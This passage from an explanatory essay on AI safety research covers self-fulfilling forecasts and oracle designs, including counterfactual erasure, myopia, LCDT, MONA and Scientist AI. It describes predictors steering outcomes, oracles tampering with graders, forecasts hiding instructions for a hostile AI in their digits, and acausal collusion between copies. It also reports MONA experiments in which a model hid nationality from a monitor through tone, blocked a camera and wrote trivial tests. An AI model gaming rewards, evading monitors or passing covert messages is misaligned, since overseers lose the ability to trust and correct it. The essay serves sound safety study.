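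Wei Dai takes the random selection from Christiano's Arbital post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Christiano's rule is to wait until the system has responded to cases before choosing which ones to use for training. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave well on training cases and differently on the rest. Christiano thinks most developers wouldn't need such a strict rule, but that it shows there is a fairly robust solution that needs relatively few resources. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) likewise propose training that never uses the effects of published predictions.

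Old records also contain outcomes that the oracle couldn't have affected, but Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that training on them could produce a different forecaster than training on erasures. Historical data contain no cases in which people would normally have read the oracle's answer and responded, so a forecaster trained on them might learn either to predict the real world, including its own influence, or to predict a world without that influence. Erasures provide examples of outcomes without that influence in cases where people would normally have read the answer, which is where the two predictions can differ.

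### The cost in questions and accuracy

If erasures happen 1% of the time, 1,000 graded answers require about 100,000 questions. At 100 questions a day, that would take nearly three years, plus the wait for the last outcomes. An erasure rate of 10% would reduce the number of questions to 10,000, but one user in ten would get no answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions at once and adding up the scores. With 100 questions in each batch, ten erasures would provide 1,000 graded answers. These would be less informative than 1,000 answers from separate occasions, because one unusual day could affect a whole batch. Developers could also train the oracle on historical data first and use the erasures to correct it.

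*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the oracle's planning world, the model it uses to evaluate possible answers, so no real answer has to be hidden. The oracle must then work out what would happen without its forecast, possibly from records in which people always had one. Without real erasures, it also loses a way to find mistakes in that calculation.

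The more basic problem is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it. In the bank example, publishing the unread probability of 20% lowers the actual probability to 15.8%. For unread probabilities between 10% and 90%, the error in this example is at most about 5.4 percentage points, but in Chan's election it is about 26 points.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the same effect in their experiment with 26 fictional companies. They trained a small neural network only when its forecasts were hidden, and its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its published forecasts were still wrong, because publishing each one raised the company's profit to 30% above the forecast. If people ask about every company equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts settles at about 19.

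An inaccurate answer is sometimes more useful than an accurate one. In Hudson's intensive-care example, the counterfactual oracle announces a 90% risk of death if doctors would give ordinary care without seeing a forecast. The announcement triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%. The forecast is then 70 points too high, but it has probably saved the patient's life. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes more generally that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want its predictions to be self-defeating.

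The answer still affects the world, and the effect may be harmful. A forecast that leads doctors to withdraw treatment, as in the earlier example, may cause a death. The design ensures only that the reward gave the oracle no reason to choose the forecast because of that effect.

Heitzig objects that anyone who asks an oracle a question expects to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it "describes the wrong world". Heitzig proposes publishing a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule instead. The simplest version combines the probability if nobody reads the answer with the fixed point that repeated refitting would reach from there. In the bank example, the oracle would say "between 10% and 20%".

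This range stays correct after publication if depositors respond to it no more extremely than they would to some single number inside it. The rule also prevents the oracle from choosing between a future with a bank run and one without. But unlike a counterfactual oracle, this oracle has to predict how readers would respond to forecasts that nobody has published. A second version of the rule includes every fixed point. Here it would give a range from 10% to 90%, which would be of little use to a depositor.

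### Limiting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of allowed messages. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. A longer list might contain every message too short to be dangerous. The oracle would still choose a message that led to its release if it could, but no message on the list would do that.

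The list also helps to define the question. If it contains the companies on a stock exchange, the oracle might get a reward of 1 for naming the one whose shares do best over the next week, 0 for the one that does worst, and evenly spaced rewards in between for the others. When answers are harder to measure, people can compare the oracle's answer with a random one. To find promising research, they could fund the project the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

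Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't remove the reward for steering the outcome. Suppose the newspaper's oracle can announce only "run" or "no run", and depositors treat these as forecasts of 100% and 0%. "Run" would be right 94.6% of the time and "no run" 91.9% of the time. An oracle that maximises its accuracy would therefore announce "run", raising the chance of a bank run from 20% without a forecast to 94.6%.

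Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem and also restrict which questions can be asked. A question is *top answer preserving* if the best answer when the oracle stays silent is still the best once people have read it. The bank question fails this test because the best answer changes from "no run" to "run". The people asking need to know in advance roughly how readers will respond, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

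Several short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits, or 32 possible answers, are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. If people ask two oracles for half of the answer each, two harmless halves may combine into a dangerous message. People can prevent this by grading the first oracle and shutting it down before consulting the second, but only if someone can check the first half on its own. Each oracle must also optimize only its reward for the current question, or it could spread a dangerous message over several questions.

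### When other answers replace the hidden one

People who lose an answer will probably ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle would then be graded in a world where people had read a second oracle's answer. If the newspaper's editors keep asking copies of the same oracle until they get a number to print, every graded outcome follows a published forecast. The training is then ordinary refitting with extra queries, and the oracle drifts from 20% towards the fixed point at 10%.

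A rule against repeating a question wouldn't be enough, since people can rephrase the question. Rubi and Johannes describe a more general problem, in which the answers to related questions reveal something about the hidden answer. For example, if an oracle's forecast of a bank run is hidden, another reader might still infer it from the oracle's forecast of how much cash the bank will need next week.

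Hiding each related answer independently would make suitable training examples very rare. With an erasure probability of 1%, two answers are both hidden once in 10,000 occasions, and three once in a million. The developers could instead make one draw for a whole topic and hide every answer about it, which would keep the rate at 1%. Someone would have to decide which questions belong to the topic, and everyone with access to the oracle would have to go without those answers whenever the draw hid them.

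#### Oracles that read each other

The problem is harder when the oracles have different owners. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if its own answer were hidden but people could read the other's. If both start from the unread forecast, each revises its answer in response to the other's, and the process can continue until they reach a fixed point.

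With two newspapers and the earlier depositors, both forecasts would move towards 10% or 90%, depending on where they started. Neither oracle would be choosing the more predictable future, because its own hidden answer doesn't affect the outcome used to score it. But the newspapers would lose the design's main practical benefit, a single forecast that doesn't depend on the starting point.

Rubi and Johannes write that only fixed points can be stable for such a pair. This is true if the oracles always agree, but two different forecasts can also be stable together. In the earlier example of the regulator who rescues the bank, suppose one oracle announces 80% and the other 20%. Each forecast is exactly right about the world in which only the other is announced. When both are announced, the public has two contradictory forecasts from oracles with perfect training records.

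#### A world without oracles

The developers could instead ask the oracle to predict what would happen if it didn't exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would still want an answer, and might build another oracle to get one. The first oracle would then predict the second one's answer and the effects of that answer. If the second also assumed it didn't exist, it would predict a third, and so on until the answers reached a fixed point or the first oracle ran out of computing power. This is a serious concern for a question about the next decade but hardly matters for one about tomorrow's weather, since nobody could build a new oracle in time.

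Imagining a world in which oracles are impossible would stop the regress. But that world may be very different from the real one, and it is unclear what would count as an oracle, since human forecasters and trading programs can also make self-fulfilling predictions. Developers also can't train on this case, because they can't make oracles impossible at random. A less drastic version keeps the oracles but supposes that nobody can ever read their answers, so building another would be pointless. Developers would have the same difficulty producing training examples for this version.

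Such premises can also mislead the oracle about everything else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model asked to assume something very unlikely may infer that something very strange has happened. An oracle asked to assume that nobody consults any oracle might infer a war or a global ban. Random erasure avoids this problem, because a random draw that hides one answer isn't evidence about anything else.

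#### A simpler predictor in its place

Rubi and Johannes' more practical suggestion is for the main oracle to predict what would happen if people instead read a forecast from a simpler oracle, which gives a fixed set of probabilities. If the simple forecast for the bank is 20%, the main oracle announces 15.8%, and the real probability of a run becomes 12.9%. The error falls from 4.2 percentage points to 2.9. In Chan's election, a simple forecast of 90% leads the main oracle to announce 64%, which raises the candidate's real chance to about 87%. The announcement is still wrong by about 22 points, but is now too low instead of too high.

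Developers could train this version by occasionally publishing the simple forecast and grading the main oracle's hidden answer. Readers would always have a forecast, so they would have less reason to ask again or build another oracle. But they would have to respond to the simple forecast as they would to the main oracle's, which probably means not telling them which one they were reading. Whoever sets the simple forecast would also influence the result somewhat. For example, a simple forecast of 80% for the bank would lead the main oracle to announce 82.1%. At least this choice is visible and made by people, and the developers can settle it before anyone asks a question.

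### Interference with the grading

Hiding the answer doesn't protect the rest of the grading process. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected to Wei Dai that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. A sufficiently capable oracle might change the recorded score or outcome without using its answer. Turner compared making the grader hard to hack with keeping a dangerous system in a box, because in both cases the developers are running something that "is looking for ways to hurt you".

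Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to do this. Training might still produce a system with an aim the developers didn't intend, a problem researchers call *inner alignment*. Wei Dai illustrated it with two possible oracles. One tries to make its answer close to the true outcome, while the other tries to make the grading machine display a good score. They behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper with the machine, so the developers can't tell from training scores which one they have.

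Wei Dai then noticed that even the first oracle might tamper with the outcome to match its answer. The developers would need an oracle that acts as though it couldn't affect the outcome. Wei Dai thought this was an unnatural kind of system for training to produce. The erasure design removes the reward for influencing readers, but whether it is safe with a very capable oracle depends on what training has produced.

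#### Messages from a hostile system

Another system might also do the tampering. Wei Dai warns that if an oracle predicts that a hostile AI or government will take control of its reward, the oracle may give answers that serve that controller.

Commenters on LessWrong worked out how this could happen despite the erasures. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price two days ahead, and in the world where nobody reads its answer, a hostile AI seizes power tomorrow. That AI could move the price to match the unread forecast. It might do so only for oracles whose answers contained hidden instructions for building it. In the far more common case where people read the answer, they might follow the instructions, and the hostile AI would appear sooner. If a second oracle's forecasting period overlapped with the first's, it could pass the instructions even further back in time.

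For this to work, the hostile AI must exist in the world where the answer is hidden, find the answer in time, and spend resources there to benefit a version of itself in a world where the draw went differently. An AI that cared only about its own future wouldn't do this. Two oracles might not need an existing hostile AI if each put the design for one in its answer, with instructions to reward the other oracle. When one answer was hidden, people might still build the AI described in the other. Each oracle would have to expect the other to cooperate, although neither could cause the other to do so.

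However, even a very small incentive is enough for the oracle to alter its forecasts if they have many decimal places. Changing a probability by one ten-thousandth lowers its expected score by only 0.00000002 points under the quadratic rule. If the honest forecast is 20%, a one-in-16-million chance of a perfect score would offset that loss. If the oracle publishes 1,000 forecasts a day with ten decimal places each, the digits can hold about four kilobytes, enough for a short program.

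Developers can reduce the risk by using short forecasting periods that don't overlap, or by hiding all the answers from overlapping periods together. They can also round each forecast to a whole percentage, which limits it to fewer than seven bits of information and lowers accuracy by at most 0.00005 points. Written reports can't be protected with so little loss, because a reader can't tell which words are unnecessary.

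## Is it enough to care only about the current question?

Hiding an answer from readers before grading it removes the oracle's reward for influencing them, but only if the oracle cares solely about its score for that answer. An oracle that also cared about later scores could use the answers that people do read to make the future more predictable. AI safety researchers call a system *myopic* if it ignores such later benefits.

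Suppose a newspaper's predictor answers one question today and another tomorrow. Today's event has a 60% chance of happening, whatever the newspaper prints, so announcing 76% would lower the predictor's score by about 0.05 points under the quadratic score. But printing 76% would also change people's plans and raise the chance of tomorrow's event from 60% to 83%, adding 0.20 points to tomorrow's score. A predictor that counts both scores gains 0.15 points from the false announcement. A myopic predictor counts only today's score, so it announces 60%.

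Myopia doesn't help when an announcement changes the outcome of the current question. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.3, announcing 67.5% instead of 60% raised the score from 0.5200 to 0.5245. That gain comes from the current question, so a myopic predictor has as much incentive to shift its announcement as any other predictor.

### How much must the predictor ignore?

Rubi and Johannes focus on per-question myopia, in which the predictor considers each question in isolation. A predictor could also give later scores less weight. In the example, the false announcement raises the predictor's weighted total score whenever that weight is above 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Mark Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, call a system "time-limited myopic" if the weight is zero. Such a system, when imitating a person, gains nothing by imitating badly now to make its task easier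 later.

If a predictor isn't myopic, the choice of score can affect whether it seeks or avoids questions. Under the quadratic score, an honest answer to a yes-or-no question earns at least 0.50 on average, so a predictor that maximises its total would benefit from being asked questions more often. Under the logarithmic score, the best possible result is zero, so every uncertain question lowers the total and the predictor would do best if people stopped asking.

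Erasures don't solve this problem. If they happen 1% of the time, today's false announcement lowers today's score by 0.05 points only when today's answer is hidden, an average loss of 0.0005 points. It raises tomorrow's score when people read today's answer and tomorrow's is hidden, an average gain of 0.00198 points. The average gain is still about four times the average loss.

Myopia *per time step* instead makes the predictor care only about what happens within, say, the next hour. If its score includes open questions, judged by how good its forecasts look at the end of the hour, it can gain immediately by changing people's expectations. If its score includes only questions settled within the hour, it may have too little time to influence anything, but it has no incentive to answer questions that take longer to settle well. Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic about using this kind of myopia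 for safe predictions.

A *consequence-blind* predictor ignores every effect of its announcement, including any effect on the outcome it is predicting. It treats the probabilities as the same whatever it announces, so it can gain only by reporting them accurately.

| What the predictor counts | Lose 0.05 today to gain 0.20 tomorrow? | Announce 67.5% to gain 0.0045 today? |
|---|---|---|
| All its scores | Yes | Yes |
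| The score on this question | No | Yes |
| Scores settled within a fixed time | Only if tomorrow's question settles in time | Only if today's question settles in time |
| This score, ignoring the announcement's effects | No | No |

Rubi and Johannes suggest that the steering that remains under per-question myopia may be fairly harmless. A prophecy that comes true through people's own choices needs their cooperation, and they would usually refuse if they disliked the outcome. But they note that it can be rational for each person to act on a forecast of a bad outcome, as when investors sell because they expect prices to fall. Depositors in a bank run are in the same position, so the argument fails for the main example here.

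### Why old data can't settle the matter

Rubi and Johannes classify oracles by three properties:

- *Factual or counterfactual.* A factual oracle predicts the real world. A counterfactual one predicts a world without its influence, for example one in which nobody reads its answer.
- *Myopic or non-myopic.* A myopic oracle considers only the present question, while a non-myopic one also considers its other answers.
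- *Causal or acausal.* A causal oracle considers what its announcement would bring about. An acausal oracle also treats the announcement as evidence about things it can't bring about, such as what other copies of the same program have announced.

An oracle that considers neither causal effects nor this kind of evidence is consequence-blind, but a counterfactual oracle may not be. Rubi and Johannes compare it to someone whose friends ask whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose an answer to impress their friends in the real world.

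Historical records can't distinguish between these oracles, because the oracle's answers had no effect on the recorded events. Suppose a newspaper trains its predictor on old bank failures and then asks it about a bank whose depositors will read the answer. Suppose also that in both cases, the chance of a run without a forecast is 20%.

| Predictor | Announcement for the old bank | Announcement for the new bank |
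|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 20% | 20% |
| Factual, gives any probability that will be accurate | 20% | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Factual, maximises its score on this question | 20% | 100% |
| Factual, maximises its total score | 20% | Whatever helps its scores most overall |

All four earn the same score in training, so the result depends on which program training happens to favour. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting. An honest predictor and a score-maximiser both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to calculate what to announce. That extra calculation never improves the score on historical data, so a preference for simple programs would make training less likely to produce a score-maximiser.

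A commenter thought that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. One of the pair replied that this was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes training towards myopia and developers cannot guarantee it or test for it. The same uncertainty applies to what an oracle does after answering. An oracle that cares about having been right would try to make its old forecasts come true if it got the chance, and historical records contain no such chances.

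The safest oracle might be one that doesn't know it exists, since it couldn't plan around its own influence. Developers would have to find and remove the knowledge of its existence inside the network, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the oracle never learned it. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle might infer that it exists from a fact as simple as machines being able to make predictions.

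### How an acausal predictor could undo myopia

Suppose the same program answers a question every day, and each day it can give up 0.05 points to make the next day's score 0.20 higher. A myopic causal predictor never makes this trade, because it counts only today's score and its choice today can't change yesterday's announcement.

A myopic acausal predictor could reason differently. Yesterday the same program faced the same choice, so if it makes the sacrifice today, it probably made it yesterday too, and today's score is already 0.20 higher. Let c be how much more likely yesterday's sacrifice seems if the program makes one today. The sacrifice then looks worthwhile whenever

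0.20 × c > 0.05

or whenever c is above 25 percentage points. Each day's predictor cares only about its own score, but together they behave as if they cared about all of them. Rubi and Johannes think this is especially likely when the oracle expects more questions before the first one resolves.

The myopic Q-learner in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma cooperated because of a similar correlation between its past and present moves, although it didn't reason about copies of itself. A capable acausal predictor would be harder to detect, because it could behave exactly like a causal one on historical data and differently only when that was to its advantage.

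### Leaving selected effects out of the score

Developers can choose which effects of a system's actions count toward its objective, instead of making the system short-sighted. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for parts of the world it calls *delicate*, meaning that what we want from them is hard to specify and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. The paper's main example is people's preferences.

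In a causal diagram, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action through that thing to its reward. The method removes the incentive by calculating the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. For the newspaper, the delicate part is how depositors respond. If the default announcement is d, the predictor scores each candidate p as

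S(p, f(d))

The second probability no longer depends on p, so the best announcement is f(d). If the default is to print nothing, the predictor announces 20%, as a counterfactual oracle would. If the default is to print 30%, it announces 24.6%. Developers must fix the default independently of the candidate, because using p as the default would restore the original incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the program can push them into the river. An ordinary optimiser pushes them. The path-specific version calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it has no incentive to cause.

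They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the service as fair game. They tried three ways of estimating how interests would have developed:

- simulating random recommendations
- assuming that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular
- keeping interests fixed at their starting values

All three reduced the drift in interests without meaningful harm to accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

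#### Objections to path-specific objectives

Some drift remained in the news service because even random recommendations changed people's interests. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions chosen for other reasons are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be most interested in content that happens to radicalise them. A recommender could harm this user just by predicting their interests well.

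The calculation also requires knowing what would happen in a situation nobody can observe, where some things respond to the real action while the delicate part responds to the default. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't provide this information. A simulator can combine the two responses, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. Developers must also decide in advance what is delicate, and the predictor could still steer through any route they overlook.

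### Assuming that nobody will respond

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) presents a proposal, which Hubinger helped to develop, that applies a similar cut to every agent in the world. LCDT stands for lonely causal decision theory. An ordinary causal reasoner works out what each possible action would cause and takes the action with the best consequences. An LCDT system first removes the last link in every causal path from its action to another agent's decision or to its own future decisions. It makes this cut only when choosing an action, so it can still learn from an accurate model in which people respond to what it does.

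One test in the proposal involves a system that doesn't know whether it is in training, with an overseer watching, or already in use. It gets 1 point for misbehaving in training, which ends the game, and 4 points for misbehaving in use. An ordinary causal reasoner may behave well in training to reach the larger reward. An LCDT system assumes that its behaviour can't affect the overseer, so good behaviour in training seems to gain it nothing. It misbehaves every time, which lets the developers discover the problem before release.

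LCDT still needs some assumption about what the other agents will do. It gets one by giving each possible action of its own a fixed prior probability and averaging the others' responses. The proposal doesn't settle how to choose these probabilities, and notes that they make no difference in its test problems. For a forecaster they do matter:

| What the predictor assumes it will announce | What it announces | Actual chance of a run |
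|---|---|---|
| 10% or 30%, equally likely | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| 10% or 90%, equally likely | 50% | 47.6% |
| 90% for certain | 90% | 90% |

The predictor doesn't choose the announcement for its effects in any of these cases. But in the last row, the assumption alone determines that a bank run happens, so whoever sets the assumption has considerable influence over the outcome.

Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, compared LCDT with a counterfactual oracle in a comment on the proposal. When a forecast travels from the oracle to a newspaper page and then to a depositor, the counterfactual oracle breaks the link between the oracle and the page, while LCDT breaks the link between the page and the depositor.

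#### What LCDT gives up

An LCDT system can't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking will have no effect. If its reward is a person's reaction to its answer, it is indifferent between all answers. Its developers therefore expected it to be most useful for simulating people or other systems. LCDT limits a forecaster less, because a forecaster can still compare its numbers with the probabilities it expects.

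The method also depends on labelling every agent correctly. If the world model describes a person as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT permits deception. Similarly, if trading programs respond to a forecast with a slope of 0.3 and the model treats them as machinery rather than agents, the predictor would have the full incentive to announce 67.5% instead of 60%.

LCDT also doesn't rule out long-term plans that don't depend on influencing other agents. The proposal describes a system that starts building a paperclip factory because it thinks its future self will probably continue the work. The system only has to leave a half-built factory behind and doesn't have to influence its future self's decision.

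### Short steps and a far-sighted judge

Myopia can also make a system useless at tasks that require planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore the planning through an overseer. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to increase the total reward for the whole task. MONA trains each step only on

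immediate reward + the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later

A plan can therefore earn credit in advance only if the overseer can see why its early steps are useful. The Google DeepMind researchers tested whether this would prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor programs could pass. It earned a higher reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

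In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. In the synthetic data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't detect this, and the model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without that information, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

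The third task was a small grid world in which a program had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and then collect the reward twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the program optimised. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead was enough to do the task properly, while looking much further led to cheating. With noisier approval, the program had to look further ahead to succeed, but at some settings it still did so without cheating.

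#### When approval depends on results

The protection failed when the overseer's approval depended on what happened next. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and rewarded the summary according to the result. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. If traders noticed the hidden signal, they would predict a high score for the summary, and the overseer would reward it without knowing why.

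This result points in the opposite direction from Liang and colleagues' finding that shopping assistants became more honest when customers rated them after seeing simulated outcomes. The two results concern different failures. Rating a system after seeing the outcome exposes a false claim made in a single conversation, but it also rewards the system for setting up a favourable outcome over several steps.

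MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each expected test and returns the stored answer. The forecaster that announces 67.5% instead of 60% also gains within one step, so MONA with an ordinary accuracy score wouldn't change its incentive. The overseer could approve forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, but that would reward the predictor for sounding right to the overseer.

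The method can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to find a move like the one that baffled experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, because the overseer wouldn't have seen its value. They prove that, assuming perfect optimisation, MONA can do at least as well as an expert whose judgement of future value it uses. But they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring and correcting bad behaviour sufficient.

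#### Replacing the perfect overseer

The grid-world experiments derived their approval from a known good solution, which a real overseer wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead computed approval from two simple classifiers. One predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to lead to cheating. Approval was the first prediction minus the second.

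| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, original data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because a program that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce either competence or cheating.

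### Long forecasts from short-sighted predictors

A myopic predictor has a similar problem with distant events. If it cares only about rewards that arrive within a month, it has no reason to be right about an election three months away, and may write whatever looks most impressive now. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) suggests splitting the forecast into a chain of monthly forecasts. In August, the predictor forecasts what it will say in September. In September, it forecasts what it will say in October, and in October it forecasts the election result. The developers grade each forecast against the next one, and the October forecast against the result.

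If the August predictor could foresee a mistake in the September forecast, the September predictor would have a reason to correct it. So the best strategy at every link is to aim for the true result. But shared biases can accumulate. If each of the three links is two percentage points too optimistic, the August forecast is six points too high. Training on the errors should reduce this.

The chain doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Arun imagines several AI companies asking the predictor whether their competitors will release new systems cautiously. It predicts that most will speed up, each company decides that waiting is too risky, and the forecast comes true.

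But the incentive may be weaker at the early links. Suppose the developers grade the August forecast by its squared distance from the September one. As in the earlier example of company profits, the predictor gains from steering only if it can make the September number less uncertain, and shifting that number's average isn't enough. The October forecast is graded against a yes-or-no result, where shifting the probability also changes the uncertainty, so the predictor has the usual incentive to steer.

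Arun also worries that the predictor might collude with its future instances to make rewards easier to earn, much as the acausal predictor would. He is unsure how serious this problem is, because it seems hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, but easier if the answers are influential or the system can act between forecasts.

### Are language models myopic?

According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), whether language models are myopic depends on the kind of myopia. Their computations aren't short-sighted, because they take into account what may come later in a text. Their training also optimizes for more than the next word. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the calculations at each word feed into predictions of later words, and training adjusts those calculations to improve accuracy over the whole sequence. Developers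 could prevent training from doing this by placing stop-gradients in the attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Training on existing text is consequence-blind, because the model's predictions can't change that text. Training stops being consequence-blind when models learn from text that AI systems have written, because those systems' earlier outputs help determine what the models have to predict. Reinforcement learning on whole replies also rewards early words for what they make possible later in the reply.

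Consequence-blind training doesn't guarantee a consequence-blind model. *Testing for Consequence Blindness in LLMs* proposes giving language models Krueger and colleagues' test, in which a learner can give up reward now to improve its own future situation. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a language model might cooperate with its future self to influence what happens next, or because it is imitating people who cooperate in the texts it has read.

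The researchers could try to separate these explanations by changing who benefits. In half the trials, they could tell the model that its move will affect its own next round, and in the other half that it will affect a stranger's. A model that cooperated equally in both might just be imitating generous people. It would be more worrying if the model cooperated only when its own next round was at stake, but imitation could still explain part of the difference because people also favour their future selves.

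## Can a predictor foresee its effects without choosing by them?

In the discussion of his post on manipulative predictions, Byrnes proposed a criterion for when a question-answering system becomes an agent. He calls the system a goal-seeker if it uses its world model to work out what its output will cause and picks the output partly for those effects. The label applies even if the system's only goal is to answer the question, because it might classify rewiring the questioner's brain as an answer.

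Byrnes therefore hoped for a system that never reasons about the effects of its output. A commenter objected that such a system could announce "You aren't going to think about ice cream", which stops being true as soon as someone reads it. To avoid mistakes like this, a predictor has to model the effects of its announcements. Byrnes's criterion allows this, provided the system doesn't use those effects to choose what to announce.

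LawZero, a non-profit founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build such a predictor in its Scientist AI project. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested" because it does not choose its predictions for their effects. In their design, a neural network forecasts the effects of any announcement someone names, and separate, inspectable code chooses what to announce.

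### Forecasting the effects of a given announcement

The training data consist of labelled statements. Most are *communication acts*, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward". Their labels record who said something, where and when, but not whether it is true. A smaller group records facts, such as measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. When the network learns to explain why someone made a claim, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues want it to explain people's goals and lies rather than copy them.

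The target of training is a *Bayesian posterior*. This is the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad prior P₀, which favours simple causal explanations, and updating it on the data D:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Training minimises a penalty J, which is zero only if all the network's answers match this posterior. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor. But the prior and the data determine it completely, so it doesn't depend on how well a published forecast would score.

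An announcement enters the model as an *intervention*, written do(announce p), which means supposing that the system publishes p for whatever reason. The network learns to answer questions of the form

Q(event | do(announce p))

The correct answer for an announcement p is f(p), the value of the outcome map. In the earlier example, with an honest forecast of 60% and a slope of 0.3, the network should answer 60% when asked about announcing 60%, and 62.25% when asked about announcing 67.5%. It can foresee that the exaggeration would raise the probability, but it gains nothing from the increase.

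Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that making such answers accurate is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which predictions change outcomes and adding the results to the data.

### What training must not reward

The design's central rule forbids rewarding or ranking a predictor for the consequences of publishing its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. The rule applies to the penalty, the method of updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. As in stop-gradient training, no signal may flow back through a published prediction. Developers also can't pick the version whose published forecasts came true most often, because that would favour versions that steer events towards their forecasts.

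Bengio and colleagues also state a formal version of the rule as a symmetry. Suppose a shuffle σ swaps futures that are equally likely under the prior and leaves the past alone. Write σQ for the predictor obtained by applying the same swap to the questions that Q answers. Training is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such shuffle,

J(σQ) = J(Q)

chance of updating σQ to σQ′ = chance of updating Q to Q′

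If training favoured one future over another equally likely one, swapping the two would change which predictor training selects, so the symmetry would fail.

Their example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The probability that it moves up is whatever the predictor announces, provided this is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor could drive the number towards +5 by announcing 75% whenever it is below +5 and 25% whenever it is above. The mirror image of that predictor would drive the number towards −5. A predictor that is its own mirror image must push equally hard in opposite directions on the two sides of zero, so it can't drive the number to +5 from every starting point.

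The predictor can still drive the number to zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because zero is its own mirror image. It could also announce a 75% chance of moving away from zero, whichever side the number is on. That would make most steps more predictable, which an ordinary accuracy score rewards, and the mirror test wouldn't detect it. Other symmetries might, but Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many a real question would have. They also require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained network will make asymmetric errors by accident. Preventing the predictor from steering towards predictable outcomes therefore depends heavily on the direct ban on rewarding it for the consequences of its announcements.

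### Who chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts?

If someone asks only for the chance of a run on the bank, the network averages over the announcements the system might make. If it assigns equal probability to every announcement from 0 to 100%, the average is 49%. That answer is unique, but announcing it would change the chance of a run to 46%.

To publish a forecast that stays accurate, the code around the network, which Bengio and colleagues call the *scaffold*, looks for a value of p that satisfies

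p = Q(event | do(announce p))

In the earlier example with a slope of 0.3, the only solution is 60%, so the scaffold publishes the honest forecast. In the bank example, it finds three solutions, 10%, 60% and 90%. The posterior gives the consequences of each solution but doesn't rank the solutions, so the scaffold has to choose.

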